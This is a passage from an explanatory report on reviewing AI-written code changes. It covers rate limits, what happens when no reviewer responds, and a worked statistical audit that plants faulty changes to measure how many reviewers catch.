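Some experimental evidence supports making changes smaller or simpler. Rahman and colleagues' *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises a study in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. However, dividing a large change into ten small ones can hide a fault that is visible only when the ten are reviewed together.

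Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey also wanted controls on the review queue, but nobody appears to have measured how a limit affects catch rates. Meta's RADAR limits some sources of AI-written changes to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. Those limits contain the damage from a faulty source, but they can't match the number of changes to the time reviewers have, because nobody has to review the changes that RADAR approves.

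The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Under RADAR, an approved AI-written change goes ahead after the delay unless someone objects. If the reviewer is ill or has 300 other notifications, the result is the same as if they had agreed. That may be acceptable for removing unused code, but a change that needs binding sign-off should stay blocked until someone decides. Because this can delay urgent work, the company needs a deputy who can take over, or staff will soon ask for a bypass.

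### A worked audit of one gate

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its required code review catches serious faults. It could plant 40 bad changes over a quarter, among about 2,000 real ones:

1. An engineer who doesn't review code for the team prepares 40 changes, each with one serious fault based on a past incident. The engineer runs the automated tests and replaces any fault that they catch, because the audit is meant to measure the people.
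2. Developers who have agreed to help submit about three of the changes a week, at random times.
3. A separate check blocks these 40 changes from merging, even if a reviewer approves them.
4. The shop decides in advance what counts as a catch. The reviewer must reject the change because of the planted fault, or ask for a correction that would remove it. A complaint about a variable's name doesn't count.
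5. After each decision, the engineer tells the reviewer what the fault was.

The shop should tell reviewers that an audit is under way, but not which changes are part of it. Knowing about the audit may make them more careful, so they will probably perform somewhat better than usual.

If reviewers stop 20 of the 40, the estimated catch rate is 50%. To see how uncertain that is, let *p* be the share stopped, *n* the number planted, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, runs between

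[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Planted changes stopped | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| 36 of 40 | 90% | 77% to 96% |

Forty planted changes are enough to distinguish a gate that catches almost nothing from one that catches most faults, but too few to detect a modest improvement. If reviewers stopped 20 of the 40 this quarter and 26 of 40 the next, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +36, so the shop couldn't be confident that anything had changed.

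The intervals are also valid only if the 40 results are independent. If the engineer used ten kinds of fault four times each, a reviewer who understood one kind might catch all four examples of it. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of changes in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 4 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 40 changes give only as much information as 16 independent ones, and the interval around 50% widens to between 28% and 72%.

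Correcting for clustering can change a conclusion. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026) compared two versions of an AI review procedure, which succeeded in 22 and 18 of 24 trials. If the versions were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about 25% of the time. The correction raised that figure to about 50%. Kwon withdrew an earlier claim about why the procedure had improved.

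The shop also needs to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected half of all changes at random would stop about 20 of the planted ones. It could submit 40 changes known to be sound and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 2, Youden's J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, well above the zero expected from random rejection.

The audit can't rank individual reviewers. If eight people share the work, each sees about five planted changes. Someone who catches half of all faults has a 1 in 32 chance of missing all five. Among eight such reviewers, the chance that at least one misses all five is 22%.
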